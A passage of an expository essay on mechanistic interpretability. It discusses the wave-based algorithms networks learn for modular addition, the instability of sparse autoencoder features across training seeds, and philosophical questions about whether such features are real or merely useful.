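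2. The network combines them with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.619. These belong to the angle 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°.
3. Each possible answer c has its own angle C and gets the score cos(A + B − C). The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 scores 1, the maximum.
4. The network does the same at the other four frequencies and adds up the scores.

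The table gives the scores for four possible answers, assuming that all five frequencies count equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

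One frequency would hardly be enough to identify the answer, because at k = 14 the answer 25 lies almost exactly where 17 does. The other frequencies separate them. Only 17 scores 1 at every frequency, because it is the only answer that differs from 130 by a multiple of 113, which is always a whole number of turns. The next-highest totals are 2.6, for 1 and 33.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with the formula, the network's loss on unfamiliar pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Ablating the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved performance.

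The mathematics was already familiar. The identities are in school textbooks, and scientists have broken patterns down into waves since Joseph Fourier did so in the early nineteenth century. The case is therefore strong evidence that researchers can recover an exact mechanism from a network, but much weaker evidence that they could recover one that uses a concept nobody holds.

### The clock and the pizza

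Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the "clock" and reported that similar networks can use another one, the "pizza". A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction (A + B)/2 or exactly opposite, so doubling its angle gives A + B either way. Its distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|, which makes the score for an answer

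|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles. One network scored 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, but the clock formula explained 75%, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well.

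A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes the two algorithms as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining the frequencies leaves one number. McCracken and colleagues therefore predicted that most networks would need only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments over a wide range of moduli supported the prediction.

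In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then compared hundreds of trained networks. Even a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published arranged pairs of numbers in the flat disc expected of a "pizza" network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in these networks. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, form a doughnut-shaped surface instead. The disc is a flattened version of this surface.

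Some researchers still use the clock algorithm to explain how networks add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them with this algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, also uses waves. All these studies found periodic representations of numbers, but they differ on how finely to divide the computation into algorithms.

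### Deriving the waves

Nanda and colleagues explained what the trained network does, but not why training produces it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the answer for two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that is strongest and best aligned at the start grows fastest until it dominates. Each neuron gives a noisy answer, but the errors cancel when the network adds the outputs of many neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same one-frequency pattern for a more general kind of addition, in which each input can be, for example, a pair of numbers, one modulo 3 and the other modulo 5.

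He and colleagues began their proof by writing the weights as waves, so they could not explain why waves are the right description. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data:

1. Fix the first number at x. In the full table of sums, each second number y goes with the answer y + x, so the data amount to a shift by x places.
2. If we shift a wave, we get the same wave with a different starting point. Most other patterns turn into something new.
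3. Early training therefore strengthens each frequency separately, without mixing it with the others.
4. Weight decay, a constant pull on every weight towards zero, eliminates neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to a different operation, XOR, and found the frequency they had predicted. Their derivation is the closest counterpart to Clausius's proof, because it shows what should form without examining a trained network. It also suggests a way to reach concepts that nobody holds, since someone who had never heard of Fourier could arrive at waves by asking which patterns keep their form when shifted.

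The derivation assumes a two-layer network whose weights start out very small, and a task with an exact rule, such as "the answer is y + x". English has no such rule. As He and colleagues acknowledge, it remains largely unclear how networks learn features from natural data.

### One network, many dictionaries

Without such a theory, researchers who study language models often rely on repeatability. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random values set by a number called a seed. If the features it finds belong to the language model, autoencoders that differ only in their seeds should find the same ones. Researchers compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They often count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means their directions are at most about 46° apart.

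In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features by this measure. Two trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

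Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

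The results depend heavily on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features:

| How the autoencoder limits features | Average number active | Variation reconstructed | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Separate threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Keeps only the 64 strongest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most repeatable method reconstructs the least, so we can't choose an autoencoder by its stability alone. Stability also varies with the number of features active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, though with 256 most of the dictionary was almost never active.

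Null controls suggest that the features' stability is not due to chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, no pair of features reached a similarity of 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched features also responded to the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next most similar feature. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stability disappeared. Automatically written labels could still score well on the random network, so testing repeatability reveals a failure that label scores can miss.

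### Stable planes, unstable features

A feature may fail to reappear even when both autoencoders have learned the same structure. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane. Three directions 120° apart can reconstruct any of them using only positive strengths. If we rotate all three directions by 60°, they work equally well, but each is 60° from the nearest original direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so none of the features match.

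Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. One autoencoder's unstable features occupy a smaller part of the space than its stable ones, and the unstable features of other autoencoders occupy largely the same part. They also built an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

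A single direction cannot capture some structures, such as the circles in modular addition. An autoencoder would have to split such a circle into pieces, and autoencoders trained with different seeds might split it in different places.

### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Lim and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who calibrated the similarity scores, supports only a weaker version. Most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared after calibration, but networks still tended to represent the same inputs as close neighbours. Calibration matters because such scores can be high for mappings known to be wrong, as the null controls on Pythia models showed.

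Small networks can use the same algorithm but distribute it quite differently across their neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Every rule that led to delayed generalisation produced the same wave-based computation. With a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer. When every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the computation spread over the equivalent of 254 neurons, and accuracy on pairs not seen in training fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. Comparing the two networks neuron by neuron could easily miss that they perform the same computation.

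### Several accounts of the same network

Underdetermination arises when incompatible accounts fit all the available evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives an example from networks that learned to combine rearrangements of a list. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts rearrangements into classes and narrows down the answer. Both explanations of the same model seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms contradict each other.

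Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can separate accounts that fitted every earlier test. Some autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, and provably recover those concepts under certain assumptions. But this method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

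Other differences need no experiment. The two sets of directions in the plane describe the same activations equally well, so choosing between them is like choosing where to put zero longitude. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. This pluralism works well for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about rearrangements if the two accounts contradict each other about the same step of the computation.

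### Useful or real?

Van Fraassen argued that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable, a view called constructive empiricism. Scientists can accept a theory and use it without believing in the unobservable things it describes. Similarly, researchers can accept a sparse autoencoder's dictionary if it reconstructs activations and helps predict behaviour, without believing that its features are the network's own working parts. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network really uses.

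Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities within the model. A realist can point out that about half of GPT-2's features recurred across autoencoders, that removing these features did the most damage, and that few features were stable when GPT-2's weights were random. If the features were only a convenient way of describing activations, it would be hard to explain why so many more of them were stable in the trained model.

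An empiricist can reply that the dispute is only about whether one way of dividing up the activations is privileged, and the share of stable features rises from 52% to 81% when researchers change how the autoencoder limits features. The realist therefore has a good case for features that recur across methods and whose removal affects the network. For unstable features, it is more reasonable to believe in the plane they share than in any particular direction within it.

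### Choosing by simplicity and unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose comparing explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They value explanations that are accurate and simple, unify different observations, appeal to general laws, succeed on new data and are hard to adjust when they fail.

They measure how well an explanation E ties observations together by

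log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

Suppose two behaviours each appear in half of all networks. They appear together in half of networks if one component produces both, but in only a quarter if separate, unrelated components produce them. Finding both in a network is therefore twice as probable if they share a component, although each behaviour, considered by itself, is equally probable in either case.

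Simplicity is harder to define. Researchers usually judge autoencoders by how few features are active, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure how much information the whole description needs. Naming one feature takes 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024 and 20 bits in a dictionary of about a million. If we ignore how strongly each feature is active, three features from the small dictionary take 30 bits and two from the large one take 40. The small dictionary therefore gives the shorter description, although counting active features would favour the large one, which may split one concept into many narrow ones.

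These virtues can conflict. McCracken and colleagues unify the clock and pizza algorithms, but their general account does not by itself imply whether the output should depend on the difference between the two inputs, which Zhong and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart. Researchers can also mistake simplicity for a small circuit, but Sager and colleagues found the same algorithm spread over nearly every neuron in a layer. And Sommerfeld's theory of hydrogen was simple and almost impossible to adjust, but it wrongly described electrons as moving in orbits.

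Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate both autoencoders and circuits poorly on unification and general laws. They see more promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running all 12,769 input pairs through the network that adds modulo 113 would establish its accuracy without explaining it. A good explanation should give nearly as strong a bound with much less calculation. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for much larger models.

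### When agreement is independent evidence

Unlike the two ways of measuring entropy, autoencoders with different seeds can easily go wrong in the same way, because they share almost everything else. In all three seed studies, the autoencoders also processed the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes their features easier to match.

| What agrees | What the methods share | What agreement makes less likely |
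|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders with different seeds | Network, data, training goal | An accident of the starting values |
| Autoencoders that limit features differently | Network, data, the idea that features are directions | A quirk of one method |
| Features in different networks | Often similar training data | A quirk of one network |
| An autoencoder and an ablation | The direction they test | A feature the network ignores |
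| A derivation from the data and the weights of a trained network | The task | A mistake in either analysis |

If a network stores a concept as a circle, every autoencoder in the first two rows may misrepresent it, and training more autoencoders with different seeds will not reveal the problem. The last row is the closest parallel to the agreement between heat measurements and spectra. Nanda and colleagues found waves by reverse-engineering a trained network, while Wang and colleagues derived them from a table of sums. Wang and colleagues already knew what others had found, so their result for modular addition was not a novel prediction, but their result for XOR was closer to one.

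A good theory can also explain why two methods disagree. Pauling used the structure of ice to calculate the entropy that was missing when two methods of determining it were compared. Nobody has done a similar calculation from the structure of GPT-2 to explain why about 10% of its features fail to reappear. Lim and colleagues expected features with many close neighbours to be less stable than isolated ones, but found the opposite.
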